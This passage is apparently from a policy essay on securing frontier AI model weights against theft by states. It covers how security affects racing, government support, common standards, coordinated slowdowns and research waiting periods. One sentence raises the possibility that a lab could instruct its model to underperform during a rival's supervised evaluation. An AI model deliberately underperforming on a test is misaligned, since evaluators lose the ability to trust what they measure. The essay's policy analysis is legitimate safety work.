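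Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with their own numbers, not Anthropic's. If a lab thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the lab wins the race, and a 60% chance if a rival does, then handing the rival the lead makes a good outcome less likely. But every lab can believe this about itself. If three labs each give themselves 80% and the others 60%, none of them will stop, even if all three would prefer that everyone did.

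The six-week delay is consistent with the February change, because Anthropic chose to delay and hadn't promised to. For a short delay, the lack of a promise makes little practical difference. But a promise gives employees and the public something to hold the company to when a pause becomes expensive, and it can reassure a rival that is deciding whether to pause as well. Anthropic remains free to resume in January even if its security is still well short of what it would need against a leading state.

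### Does security encourage racing?

Better protection for weights could make the race more intense. If a rival can copy the winning model straight away, finishing first isn't worth much, and a government may not bother to rush. In the example with a seven-month lead, reducing the risk of theft from 50% to 10% nearly doubles the winner's expected lead, from 3.5 months to 6.3, leaving aside any delay. Losing also becomes worse, because the loser can no longer count on catching up through theft.

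Secrecy can add to the pressure to race, because a country that can't spy on its rival's best model has to guess how good it is. Even if two countries are evenly matched, both may speed up as a precaution if each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. Each will then see the other spending more and become more worried. The leader could try to calm its rival by letting it test the model under supervision, but the rival would have trouble confirming that it was testing the leader's best model, or that the leader hadn't told the model to underperform.

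The best reply is that labs will probably have strong security eventually, but it matters whether they get it before or after the first major theft. Labs build models mainly to sell them, and the risk of theft hasn't stopped them so far. OpenAI and Anthropic raced each other to the frontier with security at or just below level 3. So a likely sequence is that a lab builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research, a foreign state copies it, and the lab's government then imposes strict security. The two countries then have the same model and neither can see what the other is building with it, which gives both strong reason to hurry.

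A leader has more time if it secures its model before a rival can steal it. For example, a leader might estimate that, in the worst case, a rival with a copy of its model could reach superintelligence in five months. If the rival would need at least another 12 months to build a similar model itself, preventing the theft lets the leader plan around 17 months instead of five. The leader could use some of the extra year for safety work or for negotiating with the rival.

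That reply seems stronger to us, because weak security has clearly not prevented a race. But it depends on labs being able to keep out a leading state, which nobody has shown they can do, and on the leader using its extra time to be careful. If a government used that time to pull further ahead, its rival would have good reason to panic, and the worry about racing would be justified.

### Help from the government

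A government can reduce the cost of security and the risk of theft. Brundage wants it to fund research into confidential computing, offer chip companies tax credits, and support free software that shows labs how to let staff use a model while preventing them from copying it. A company has little reason to pay for work its competitors can use. Gekker and colleagues likewise argue that no single company can justify some security measures commercially, and their experts ranked partnerships between government and labs sixth in importance.

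The government could help labs in some ways that would cost it almost nothing. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, proposes that intelligence agencies use both classified and public channels to warn labs about attempts to steal from them. It also proposes that one federal agency take charge of the sector and that labs set up a centre for sharing information about attacks. The Department of Energy already gives electricity companies similar support.

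Aschenbrenner went further and argued that only a government project could make theft very unlikely. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme on security, China would probably still get the weights if stealing them were its top priority. This is a single opinion from 2024, but the SL5 draft also expects labs to need some government help.

Government help would come with problems. The government has lost plenty of its own secrets, including millions of security clearance files that Chinese hackers stole from its personnel office. The Cipher Brief also recommends that officials learn what labs' unreleased models can do. That would help them decide what to protect, but each briefing creates another document that a spy could steal. And strict citizenship rules could drive away some of the researchers who gave the lab its lead.

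### The same rules for everyone

Common standards remove much of the disadvantage of acting first. If every American lab has to accept the same two-month delay, none loses ground to the others.

They also make each lab's security work more effective, because a thief needs only one good model. Imagine two labs with almost equally capable models, each with a 50% chance of having its weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least one model is 75%. If one lab reduces its risk to 10%, that chance falls to 55%, and if the second lab then does the same, it falls to 19%. The first lab's work reduces the chance by 20 percentage points and the second lab's by 36, so a lab has more reason to pay for security if it expects its rival to do so too.

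The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a common standard. Amodei notes that it recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's arrangement with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees.

A shared commitment is useful because no company has to go first. Evaluators can report how good a lab's security is, but someone still has to build it. The accord's effect on theft will depend on whether evaluators check things like who can read the weights, and on what happens to a company that does badly. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that finds them too expensive could drop them, as Anthropic did with its own promise.

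Amodei wants Congress to require labs to assess their security each time they start training a new frontier model. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that the government could slow AI development by limiting the computing power labs use for AI research, or by blocking training and deployment until a lab's safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards labs for making their technology safer.

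The second approach is attractive for weight security because a lab that secured its systems early could train its next model sooner than a competitor that had put off the work. But it would be hard to decide when security is good enough. Lifland prefers limits on computing power and expects disputes over whether a model is safe to train. Officials could verify some security rules fairly easily, such as a cap on outgoing data, but nobody can yet test whether a lab would withstand a state's top-priority operation.

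### Slowing down together

Labs could also agree to slow down while they improve their security. Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who head those companies, responded favourably. In July, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs had already signed a letter saying society may need the option to buy time to "develop security measures", among other things (quoted in Reece, 2026).

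Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A leader has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down together, since that would preserve its lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let a government set the pace, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

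The most concrete proposal is Amodei's suggestion that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

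A shared four-month wait would help security, because security staff can keep working while research slows. But the SL5 Task Force allows six months for the final move to level 5, starting after the lab has finished its buildings and chips, so the wait can't make up for starting those late.

A waiting period also makes theft more damaging. The lab has promised not to use its best model for research for 60 days, but a thief who copies it on the first day can start using it immediately. If the model doubles research speed compared with the thief's existing tools, the thief gains two months of research during the wait. Labs should therefore strongly protect a new model before the wait begins.

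How much the United States can slow down also depends on its lead over China. If American labs are nine months ahead and all give up four, they keep five months at most. Amodei thinks that this kind of slowdown, with the right precautions, can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making them that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely.

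Security alone should take less time than that. An emergency programme might take about a year with the government's help, or several years if it waited for new chips, so even a fairly modest agreement with China could give labs much of the time they need. Each side would also want strong security before it signed. Otherwise, a country that promised to stop training large models could still steal a new one, and inspectors watching its data centres would see no training run.
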